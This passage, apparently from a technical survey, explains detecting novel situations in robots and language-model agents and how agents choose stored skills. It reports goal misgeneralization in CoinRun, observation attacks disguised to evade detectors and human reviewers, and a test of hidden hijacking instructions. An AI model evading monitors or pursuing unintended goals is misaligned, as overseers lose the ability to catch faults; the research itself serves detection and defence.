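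Scarce data may be part of the reason. SAFE had at most 14 successful runs for calibration in this test. With 14 runs and α = 10%, the rank formula sets the margin by the single most extreme run, which makes the detector insensitive.

Training the probe on disturbed runs teaches it which changes to ignore, and in this test it raised the F1 at α = 10% from 0.17 to 0.45. But calibrating on disturbed runs barely changed that F1, and at α = 2% it lowered the F1 in all four settings. This is probably because successful runs in cluttered scenes have higher scores, which widens the band. A wider band prevents false alarms but misses more failures.

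More variety isn't always better. When Rajaprakash and colleagues used changes of lighting, table colour and grammar instead of irrelevant objects and simple rewording, F1 scores were generally lower. They acknowledge that SAFECAST may still fail under disturbances unlike those it trained on, and that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee, which would require calibration runs with the same mixture of conditions as deployment, and nobody knows that mixture in advance.

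Failures can be easier to collect in simulation. A probe trained on simulated runs and calibrated on real ones had an F1 of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for one that used only the small set of real runs. A warehouse engineer could let a simulated robot crash on wet floors, then calibrate the detector on successful real trips, including some that pass new posters. If the posters raise the scores on those trips, the band widens until the robot can pass them without an alarm, but with the wider band, the robot may also drive onto water without one.

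## Which changes escape detection?

If a band is too wide to detect the water, an engineer can narrow it. But no threshold or score can detect some changes, because the agent's experience afterward is too similar to its experience before.

### An upper limit on detection

Suppose a gate sorts the robot's speed errors into three sizes:

| | Small error | Medium error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
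| Dry floor | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Slightly damp floor | 80% | 12% | 8% |

If the gate raises an alarm only at large errors, it does so on 8% of damp brakings and 2% of dry ones, a gap of 6 percentage points. If it also raises an alarm at medium errors, the rates are 20% and 10%, a gap of 10 points. No other rule based on these sizes gives a wider gap. The widest possible gap is the total variation distance:

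TV = max<sub>A</sub> |P<sub>new</sub>(A) − P<sub>fam</sub>(A)|

P<sub>fam</sub> and P<sub>new</sub> are the distributions of what the gate receives before and after the change, and A can be any set of readings. The readings that trigger the alarm are one such set, so a gate with false-positive rate α satisfies

true-positive rate ≤ α + TV

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies this limit to monitors of AI agents. The limit covers everything the monitor receives, including stored records for comparison, so a better algorithm can't overcome it.

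More steps provide more evidence. The total variation distance between two long streams is hard to calculate, but KL divergence is easier because the average divergences of successive steps add up. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Suppose a change adds 0.0001 nats (units based on natural logarithms) of divergence per step. After 100 steps the total is 0.01 nats, and the square root of half that is about 0.07, so any detector's true-positive rate is at most about 7 percentage points above α. After 5,000 steps the total is 0.5 nats, and the limit is 50 points.

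Even these limits are generous. If the robot's errors are independent and Gaussian, 0.0001 nats corresponds to a shift in the average of 1.4% of a standard deviation. The best possible test can then do only this well:

| Steps | Time at ten steps a second | Pinsker's limit for α = 5% | Best possible test at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 12% | 6.6% |
| 5,000 | 8 minutes | 55% | 26% |
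| 43,000 | 72 minutes | none | 90% |

A wet floor is much easier to detect when the robot brakes hard. If the model predicts 1.4 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the wet floor shifts the average to 1.7, braking once provides more than 100 nats of evidence. Thousands of steps at walking pace on the same floor may provide none.

The divergence also depends on how the gate summarises its data. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) applied a kernel test, which smooths two batches of data and then compares them, to a change that preserved the data's covariance. The test had an AUROC of only 0.60 with the usual amount of smoothing, but 1.00 with a quarter of that amount or less. The data contained enough evidence to detect the change, so a test that misses a change doesn't prove that the change is undetectable.

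### Learning to detect novelty without examples of it

The limit assumes that the engineer knows both distributions, but an engineer setting up a gate usually has only familiar data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when such data are enough, and they extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets ever closer to the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, for every kind of novelty in a given set.

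Detection isn't learnable in this sense if familiar and new situations can produce the same readings and nobody knows how common the new ones are. In the table of speed errors, suppose a missed damp floor and a false alarm are equally bad. If half of all brakings are on damp floors, a medium error should trigger an alarm, because it occurs in 12% of damp brakings and only 8% of dry ones. If a tenth are on damp floors, it shouldn't. Dry-floor data contain no information about how common damp brakings are, so collecting more doesn't help.

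Fang and colleagues also found that detection can fail when the two kinds of situation never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result. They showed that it holds even if the detector may be any rule at all and the number of examples needed may differ from case to case. The two groups' results depend on these assumptions:

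| Assumption about familiar and new situations | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| They may overlap, and the share of new ones is unknown | No |
| They never overlap but may be arbitrarily close | Not in general |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and either density is smooth to a known degree | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the number of possible inputs is finite | Yes, if the detector is flexible enough |

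The gap helps because each familiar example then shows that nearby situations are familiar too. Suppose the robot has carried crates of 20 and 32 kilograms, and the engineer knows that a new kind of load always differs from every familiar one by more than 5 kilograms. Loads of 15 to 25 and 27 to 37 kilograms must then be familiar. A load of 26 kilograms triggers an alarm that may be false, but more examples will cover such in-between loads. Without the gap, a trip with 20 kilograms would not show that a load of 20.1 kilograms is familiar.

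If all familiar loads also lie within a known range, such as 0 to 100 kilograms, the engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this for a gap and for smooth densities. Without such a range, the algorithm still stops eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every case.

The finite-input condition is less helpful than it looks. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible versions. Fang and colleagues also show that the class of detectors must then include nearly every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and new.

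In a warehouse, the assumption of a gap is reasonable for some changes but not for others. A forklift in an aisle that never had one may be far from anything in training. But a floor can be anywhere between dry and wet, so no gap separates the floors where the policy works from those where it fails. Fang and colleagues similarly distinguish novelty far from the training data from novelty near it. They show that a detector based on distance to the nearest examples can learn to recognise the far kind under suitable conditions, and they leave a theory of the near kind as an open question. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

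### Why density models fail

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no single number computed from one input can distinguish every changed distribution from the familiar one, even if the engineer knows the familiar distribution exactly.

Suppose the robot's errors in speed and in turning are independent standard Gaussians, so their joint density depends only on the pair's distance from zero. A fault then makes the two errors always equal but leaves the distribution of that distance unchanged. The density score uses only this distance, so it has the same distribution with and without the fault, and its AUROC is 0.5. A gate that subtracted one error from the other would detect the fault at once, because two independent errors are almost never equal. However, that gate would miss any fault that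 left the difference unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why the image models rated house numbers as more likely than their own training images. They think it more plausible that the models are wrong than that such images lie in a dense but rarely visited part of the training distribution. The assumption behind the typicality test is that they may lie there. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles, so a perfect model would give it a probability of zero.

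A tiny modelling error can cause this failure. In the paper's example, there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 possible novel ones. The model wrongly moves 1% of its probability to the novel images, spread evenly. Each familiar image now has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each novel image has a slightly higher probability of 1 in a million. Yet the model's average log-likelihood on familiar images falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83, and 99% of the images it generates are familiar. With only 100 novel images, moving 0.01% of the probability would also give each one a probability of 1 in a million. An engineer who judges the model by how well it fits held-out familiar data would hardly notice the error.

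Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether the collections of familiar and novel images overlap. If they do, perfect detection is impossible, and a worse model may detect better. To demonstrate the second point, they treated one trained image model as the true source of familiar images and used photographs of celebrities as the novel ones. The true model had an AUROC of 0.96, and an imperfect copy reached 0.98. The typicality test may be useful under either explanation, because an unusually high likelihood can also indicate a modelling error.

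### A goal that moves out of sight

Some changes do not affect anything the agent receives. For example, a manager might move a delivery point only on a plan in the office, while the robot receives neither a reward nor a new instruction. The total variation distance between the distributions of what the robot receives on these trips and on ordinary ones is then zero, so no gate can raise an alarm more often on these trips than on ordinary ones.

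Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiments on a moved goal, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and reaching it earned a reward. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and made its way competently to the end. It had apparently learned to move right, which had always earned the same reward as fetching the coin.

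The policy didn't receive the reward as an input, so the missing reward could not change the agent's behaviour. But the coin was visible on the screen, which makes CoinRun a milder case than the plan in the office. A novelty score computed from the images could have detected the coin's unusual position, though a score based on predicting the next image might well have missed it, because the game's dynamics were unchanged.

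Detecting the change correctly would still not have identified the agent's intended goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. The training reward fitted both "find yellow things" and "find lines", so an agent that detects the difference still has to determine which goal its designers intended.

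More varied training can make detection less important. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent collected it far more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In the maze, agents trained with the goal in one corner kept heading there, and this persisted until the training goals were spread over quite a large region.

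*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that continued to learn in the changed levels, without any information about reward, pursued the coin correctly. This is possible only because the images show the coin. To detect the unannounced change of plan, the robot needs a new source of information. If someone at the delivery point has to scan each crate, the first missing scan is evidence that the crate has gone to the wrong place.

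### Drift that the gate absorbs

Gradual change can escape a gate that keeps updating its idea of normal. Suppose the gate compares the robot's speed error on each trip with a running average, and raises an alarm when the error is more than 0.05 metres per second above it. After each trip, the average moves a tenth of the way towards the new error. If the floor gets slightly damper every day and the error grows by 0.003 per trip, the average follows close behind. The gap between them levels off at

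0.003 / 0.1 = 0.03

so the alarm never goes off. After 100 trips, the error is 0.3, as large as on the wet floor that set off the alarm immediately. Apart from random noise, this gate misses any drift slower than 0.005 per trip, however far it eventually goes.

A gate that compared each error with a fixed reference from the first day would raise an alarm on the 17th trip. Old data help because the divergence between two Gaussians grows with the square of the distance between their averages. If the error shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation per week, the gate gets about 2,700 times as much evidence from one braking when it compares it with data from a year ago instead of last week.

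A fixed reference also reacts to harmless changes, such as worn tyres and replaced cameras, so the gate would eventually raise an alarm on every trip. An engineer can keep both references and let the running average move only within a set limit of the fixed one. Beyond that limit, someone has to check the robot, including its stopping distance, before the gate accepts the new readings as normal.

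### Deliberate disguise

An adversary may choose changes that the detector is bad at catching, so a detector that catches 95% of random faults may catch far fewer deliberate ones.

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) studied adversaries who can alter what an agent observes. If the altered observations have the same distribution as normal ones over a whole task, no detector can do better than guessing. The agent may still misjudge its surroundings and lose reward.

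An adversary can do less damage if it must remain undetectable. In a one-step example where the agent normally earns a reward of 1, an adversary can reduce the reward to 0 if it doesn't mind being detected, but only to 1/6 if it must remain perfectly undetectable. A good detector can therefore be useful even if it never catches an adversary, because it limits the damage an adversary can do without being detected.

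Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this in four simulated control tasks. They gave the agent a detector, PEDM with a cumulative sum, set to a false-positive rate of 3%. It detected earlier kinds of attack almost every time, but rarely detected attacks disguised to stay close to normal experience. They also showed recordings of two of the tasks to ten people, who readily recognised the earlier attacks as suspicious but accepted the disguised attacks almost as often as normal behaviour. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference between those two acceptance rates.

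Making the policy itself more resistant is not enough either. One standard method improved the agent's performance by 61% on average against small alterations, but by only 15% against large ones. Another improved it by 10% and 8%, respectively.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call for better detectors, policies that take the detector's output into account, and observation channels that are harder to tamper with. Running several different tests can also help. In *How fine a change can moments see?*, an adversary tried to evade the kernel test and several others. The kernel test still detected the change, and the attempt made the change obvious to a covariance test that had previously missed it.

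The total variation limit is a reason to use independent sensors, because they give the gate more data. To escape detection, an adversary who controls only the camera would have to keep its images consistent with readings from an accelerometer they can't alter. The sensors aren't independent if both send their readings through the same computer, because someone who controls that computer can alter both.

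### Forced alarms

An adversary can also make familiar situations look new to the gate, so that robots stop unnecessarily. A low false-positive rate measured under ordinary conditions does not protect against this. The San Francisco blackout was not an attack, but it shows how much disruption can follow when many vehicles request help at once.

Making changes harder to disguise can make alarms easier to force. If either of two sensors can stop the robot, an adversary who controls one can't hide a change from the other but can stop the robot at will. Requiring both sensors to agree keeps the adversary from forcing a stop alone, but lets them prevent one.

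With three separate sensors, the engineer can require any two to agree before the robot stops. Suppose each uncompromised sensor detects water on 90% of wet trips and raises a false alarm on 2% of dry ones, independently of the others. If an adversary keeps the third sensor silent, the other two still stop the robot on 81% of wet trips. If the adversary makes the third sensor raise an alarm on every trip, the robot stops on about 4% of dry trips instead of all of them. The engineer can also reduce the harm from both kinds of interference by letting one alarm slow the robot and requiring two to stop it.

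## How do language-model agents decide whether a stored skill applies?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions, such as looking up flights, editing files or running other software. Many of these agents keep procedures from earlier tasks. A stored plan is a list of steps the agent worked out for a past request. A skill is more general, and is usually a text file with a name, a short description and instructions, sometimes with code attached. When a new task arrives, the agent searches its collection for the entries most similar to the request, adds them to the model's input, and follows them. The collection is a kind of policy library, and the similarity score is the reverse of a novelty score, since a high value means the task is familiar.

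The form in which an agent stores its experience strongly affects its performance. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3-Codex either cleaned-up records of five successful runs or a skill written from the same runs. On a set of command-line tasks, it succeeded 59% of the time with neither, 45% with the records and 75% with the skill. A skill written from five failed runs lowered its success rate to 52%. Comparisons of runs with and without stored experience showed that skills helped mostly by making the order of steps and checks more consistent, and rarely by supplying a missing fact.

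### Reusing a plan to book a ticket

*A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) describes the AgentReuse system. In its example, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow. GPT-4 takes about 25 seconds to write a seven-step plan: work out the date, look up the weather, flights and trains, compare prices, check the user's calendar and recommend a trip. Another user then asks for a ticket from Changsha to Shanghai for tomorrow. The assistant could reuse the plan, though not the answer, by changing the cities and date.

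AgentReuse handles each request as follows:

1. A small language model assigns the request to a category of intent, here "book", and picks out the parameters: the day after tomorrow, Hefei and Beijing.
2. The system removes the parameters, which leaves "Book a ticket from to".
3. It converts the remaining text into an embedding and computes the cosine similarity with earlier requests in the same category.
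4. If the highest similarity is at least 0.75, it runs the matching plan with the new parameters.
5. Otherwise, the large language model writes a new plan, and the system stores it.

If the request fits no category, the model writes a plan that the system doesn't store. Without step 2, the two ticket requests would fall below 0.75, and the second user would wait another 25 seconds for the same plan. Matching a request takes about 0.02 seconds.

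Li and colleagues tested AgentReuse on 2,644 requests to Chinese voice assistants. Its precision, the share of reuses that were right, was 99.3%. Its recall, the share of reusable requests that it matched, was 95.1%. These figures imply that 2,590 of the requests could reuse an earlier plan and only 54 could not, which gives the following counts:

| Method | Correct reuses (of 2,590) | Wrong reuses (of 54) |
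|---|---|---|
| GPTCache, an older system that compares whole requests | 2,183 | 25 |
| AgentReuse without removing parameters | 2,140 | 7 |
| AgentReuse searching all categories | 2,479 | 36 |
| AgentReuse | 2,464 | 17 |

AgentReuse therefore treated almost a third of the non-reusable requests as familiar, despite its precision of 99.3%. So few requests in the test needed a new plan that always reusing a plan would have been right for 98% of them, compared with 94.6% for AgentReuse.

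Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 increased precision and lowered recall. Accuracy also fell, but nearly any stricter rule will lower accuracy when 98% of requests are reusable. This test is therefore a poor guide to the best threshold for an assistant that receives more varied requests. Li and colleagues estimate that about 30% of real requests are identical or similar to earlier ones. If only 30% were reusable and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 requests would lead to about 285 correct reuses and 220 wrong ones. The reusable share may be higher, since two requests can share a plan without being similar as a whole. An error rate based on 54 cases is also uncertain.

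Removing the parameters adds 324 correct reuses and 10 wrong ones, or about 32 correct for each wrong one. Each correct reuse saves about 32 seconds of planning, so the agent saves about 17 minutes for each wrong reuse. By the rule for setting thresholds, removing the parameters is worthwhile unless one wrong plan does more harm than a 17-minute wait. A ticket to the wrong city might do that much harm, though a wrong weather report probably wouldn't.

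### Relevance and applicability

Suppose a third user asks for a ticket from Hefei to Tokyo. The system removes parameters such as "Tokyo" before comparing requests, so this request is identical to the first and their similarity is 1. But the stored plan is to search for trains to Tokyo, and it has no step for checking whether the traveller needs a visa. The plan is relevant because it is about booking tickets, but it isn't applicable, even though the request would pass any similarity threshold.

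Reinforcement learning has a standard way to state where a skill applies. In the options framework, a reusable skill is an option with three parts:

option = ⟨I, π, β⟩

The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The agent follows the policy π while the option runs, and β(s) is the probability that the option ends in state s. For the warehouse robot, the initiation set of an option for braking on a wet floor from 2 metres per second could exclude every state in which the robot is closer to a rack than its stopping distance of 0.68 metres. The travel plan's initiation set would exclude trips abroad.

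Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Not to Imitate* that text retrieval has no equivalent of an initiation set. Retrieval ranks skills by how well they match the request, and the agent then tends to treat the best match as instructions. AgentReuse requires a minimum similarity, unlike a policy library that always selects its closest entry, but this threshold still tests whether a skill is relevant rather than whether it applies.

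Even a skill that applies may not be worth loading, because the agent might do just as well without it. An option's initiation set contains the states where the option can start, which may include many where it doesn't help.

### Choosing from 34,000 skills

Early tests of skills gave the agent a few that suited the task. In one example, the skills for a task about floods included the exact web address of the data and code for counting flood days. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made the tests more realistic by adding 34,198 skills from public repositories. They ran three models three times on each of 84 tasks and measured how often they succeeded:

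| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Tailored skills, which the agent may load or ignore | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Search of the whole collection, including tailored skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search of the collection without tailored skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
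| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

With only untailored skills available, the two weaker models did slightly worse than with no skills. The differences of 2.0 and 0.8 points amount to about five and two runs out of 252, so they are weak evidence that the untailored skills did harm. It is much clearer that these skills failed to provide the benefit of tailored ones, which had raised Kimi's success rate by 17 points.

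Claude stayed 3.0 points above its baseline, perhaps because it was more selective. It loaded a skill in only 16% of these runs, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen. But Claude also failed to load good skills. When it had the tailored skills and could choose freely, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs.

Agents also have more trouble picking the right skill from a larger collection. Jiang and colleagues gave agents pools that always contained the skill meant for the task. As the pools grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that were meant for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. If each pool had one such skill, opening skills at random would give 20% and 1%, so the agents did only somewhat better than chance.

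Yet the agents' success on the tasks remained stable. Some agents failed when they used the intended skill, and others succeeded with a related one. A test that counts any choice except the intended skill as an error therefore overstates how often agents wrongly treat a situation as familiar.

### Opening a skill that the task doesn't need

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leave a skill alone when it doesn't apply. The researchers wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but did not need its procedure. They tested six models in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and edit files. The agent saw only each skill's name and short description until it chose to open the file.

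The models that scored best on tasks within a skill's scope also tended to open skills more often when they didn't apply. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two of the highest scorers, each opened an unnecessary skill on seven of the nine tasks where the models disagreed. The models all made the same choice on the other 44 tasks. They avoided the skill when the mismatch was clear, such as the name of a different software framework, and opened it for some requests for documents on the skill's topic. The correlation between high scores and unnecessary opening is only suggestive, because it covers six models and rests on nine tasks.

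One possible explanation is that the models differ in how readily they open skills. On 177 tasks where a skill did apply, GPT-5.5 opened it 97% of the time and GLM-5.1 only 32%. Once they had opened the skill, they followed about the same share of its instructions, 63% and 64%. The benchmark gives no credit for a skill that stays closed, so a model that opens skills readily scores high on tasks where they apply, but it makes more mistakes on tasks where they don't. A higher threshold for opening skills would prevent some of those mistakes, but the model would also miss useful skills more often. To avoid both problems, it has to get better at judging which skills apply.

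A model can also read a skill's instructions and decide not to follow them, so opening a skill doesn't necessarily mislead it. Partial use seems to be more harmful. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs that opened the right skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. When the model followed the skill closely, it completed more of the task than without skills. When its combined score for following steps and avoiding forbidden actions was below about 0.5, it completed less. An agent that follows only part of a procedure may commit to a tool or file format and then fail to use it properly. But a run that goes wrong for another reason may also score low on both skill use and task completion, so the comparison doesn't prove that partial use caused the loss.

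### What an unsuitable skill does to the answer

In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a skill more directly. They ran each of 199 tasks in mathematics, logic and medical calculation once under each of three conditions. The agent solved 81.4% of the tasks without a skill, 83.4% with the skill meant for the task, and 78.4% with the highest-ranked other skill from a keyword search.

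In 169 of the 199 tasks, the unsuitable skill did not affect whether the answer was correct and only added overhead, such as longer output or more waiting. It turned a right answer into a wrong one in 12 tasks, and the totals imply that it did the reverse in six. The overall drop in correct answers was not statistically significant. The harm persisted in only six of the 12 harmed tasks when they were rerun, so some of the original changes were probably due to chance. The skill meant for the task also added only overhead in 142 cases, because the model could usually solve the problem without it.

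These tasks require only an answer, so an unnecessary skill mostly wastes text. An agent that acts on accounts or files could do more damage at the same error rate. If it used unsuitable skills in 10,000 tasks and 3% of those tasks resulted in lasting harm, as six in 199 did here, it would cause harm about 300 times.

### The skill imitation trap

Lin and colleagues studied how a retrieved skill can push a model towards the wrong tool. They used cases where a skill resembled the task but the task needed a different tool or none. A language model gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a score called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Just before the model named a tool, they measured the wrong-tool margin:

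m = highest logit of a wrong tool − highest logit of the correct tool or of using no tool

A positive margin means the model prefers a wrong tool. The margin was 7.31 without any skills and rose to 10.71 with two retrieved skills that contained only a goal, a procedure and a list of tools. Lin and colleagues call this the skill imitation trap, because the model copies a procedure that worked in a similar case. The margin fell to 2.26 when the skills also included a description of when not to use them.

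The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the margin, which is the difference between their logits. At a margin of 7.31, the wrong tool is about 1,500 times as likely as the best alternative. At 10.71 it is about 45,000 times as likely, and at 2.26 about ten times. The added text therefore greatly weakened the preference for the wrong tool but did not reverse it on average.

Part of the improvement came from the extra length, since neutral filler of the same length lowered the margin to 6.60 and more procedure lowered it to 5.14. To test whether the content mattered too, Lin and colleagues kept the warnings in place but blocked the model from attending to them when it chose a tool. On Qwen3-8B, a small model, this raised the preference for wrong tools by 3.45 logits, while blocking a random stretch of the same length had no such effect.

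The trap concerns cases where the skill doesn't apply, and a typical set of tasks contains many where it does. The next table gives success rates on two benchmarks, one for calling software functions and one, AppWorld, for completing tasks in simulated apps:

| Model and test | No skills | Procedure only | Procedure and conditions of use | Full version with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, functions | 34.1% | 33.9% | 35.3% | 38.9% |
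| Qwen3-14B, functions | 39.9% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, functions | 43.5% | 46.8% | 46.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, functions | 52.0% | 53.4% | 51.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | 29.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, AppWorld | 33.3% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | 62.5% | 66.1% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, AppWorld | 35.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 54.8% |

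Skills that contained only a procedure raised the score in six of the eight tests, by as much as 18 points. An engineer who looked only at average scores would install them and might never notice the cases where they reinforce a wrong choice. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so this effect may be weaker in models that reason before acting.

### Stating when a skill applies

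In the full version, called Boundary-Aware Skill Memory (BASM), each skill has four extra fields. For the travel plan, they might be:

- Condition of use: both cities are in mainland China.
- Warning sign: the train search finds no route.
- Avoidance rule: do not recommend a foreign trip before checking visa rules.
- Recovery note: if the train search fails, compare flights only.

The first field is an initiation set written in words. This is easier to write than a mathematical set, but the model has to interpret it correctly. Conditions of use were not enough by themselves, since skills with a procedure and conditions did worse than no skills in two of the eight tests.

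The full version did best in all eight tests, though on function calls it beat plain procedures by only about one and three tasks out of 800 for the two larger models. In a test with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 5.9% of the time with the full version, compared with 8.0% without skills and 10.0% with plain procedures. But Qwen3-8B also completed fewer useful tasks in that test, 35.9% with the full version compared with 41.0% without skills.

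BASM derives the warnings from failed runs, so they may not cover a new kind of failure. For example, the plan may contain no warning about visas if nobody has ever asked for a foreign trip. BASM also shows the model these fields only if they overlap enough with the current situation.

### Learning from runs with and without the skill

Guo and colleagues use past results to decide when an agent should load a skill. A list of successes is a poor guide because the agent might have succeeded anyway. In 240 pairs of runs, one with the skill and one without, the agent was right in both runs 204 times, only with the skill 23 times, only without it 7 times, and in neither run 6 times. A list of successes with the skill would include 227 runs, but only 23 of them depended on the skill.

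Their method, SkillApt, stores the result y of each pair. It sets y to 1 if the skill turned a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if it did the reverse and ½ if correctness was the same. For a new task, SkillApt finds up to five of the most similar past tasks for that skill, and computes

p = (0.5 + Σ w<sub>j</sub> y<sub>j</sub>) / (1 + Σ w<sub>j</sub>)

where w<sub>j</sub> is the similarity to past task j. It loads the skill if p is above 0.5. Suppose the skill helped in a task with similarity 0.6, made no difference in one with 0.4 and did harm in one with 0.2. Then p is 1.3/2.2, or 0.59, and the agent loads the skill. If the first and last results were the other way round, p would be 0.41. With no past results, p is exactly 0.5 and the agent leaves the skill out.

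Guo and colleagues tested 20 skills on 160 new tasks, with 12 earlier pairs for each skill:

| Rule for loading the skill | Tasks solved | Skill loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81.9% | 0% |
| The model judges from the text of the task and skill | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| Past successes with the skill only | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| SkillApt | 91.3% | 26.3% |
| Paired results, ignoring similarity between tasks | 89.4% | 25.0% |
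| Written conditions derived from the same pairs | 85.6% | 33.1% |

SkillApt solved as many tasks as a rule that loaded the skill almost every time, and used about a third less text per task. But the rule that ignored similarity did nearly as well as SkillApt, with no significant difference between them. SkillApt may therefore have learned mainly which skills are worth loading, and little about when each one helps. The written conditions did worse in this comparison, but they were a simplified imitation of BASM under a strict length limit.

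In a second test with 12 other skills, using the skill turned a right answer into a wrong one on 20 tasks. SkillApt loaded the skill on 3 of those tasks, while the model that judged from the text loaded it on 19. Much of SkillApt's advantage came from medical calculations, where it had so few past results that it never loaded a skill. That happened to be right there, but it would have been a mistake if the skills had been useful.

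The method also needs two runs for every stored result and a reliable way to check the answer. This is easy for a logic puzzle, but to test a ticket-buying skill, the agent would have to plan the trip twice without buying anything, and someone would have to judge the results. Paired results therefore suit skills that the agent uses often and can test easily. Written conditions are better for rare or expensive tasks because they need no paired runs.

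### Checking before committing

An agent can also load a skill it is unsure about and decide later whether to act on it. BASM checks each proposed tool call against the conditions and avoidance rules of the matching skills. It uses exact comparisons where it can and a language model for unclear cases, and it can block or revise the call before it runs. If a call fails and the agent can observe the failure, BASM adds a recovery note before the next step. Without this repair step, Qwen3-8B's success rate in AppWorld fell from 36.3% to 29.2%, slightly below its score without skills, while its score on function calls hardly changed.

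Liu and colleagues tried a longer check, in which the agent attempts the task, judges its own result, and rewrites the retrieved skills to suit the task before starting again. When the collection contained tailored skills, this raised Claude's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because Kimi misjudged which skills were useful. Claude gained nothing when the collection had no tailored skills. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line tasks, rewriting the skills helped all three models tested. The benefit seems to depend on whether the agent has retrieved something useful to rewrite and whether the model can recognise its own mistakes.

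Trying a stored skill to see whether it works is safe in a test environment, but an agent with a user's credit card might buy a ticket during the trial. A travel assistant can search for flights at little risk with a plan that may not fit. Before it pays, it should check the cities, the date and the visa rules, because it may not be able to cancel the ticket.
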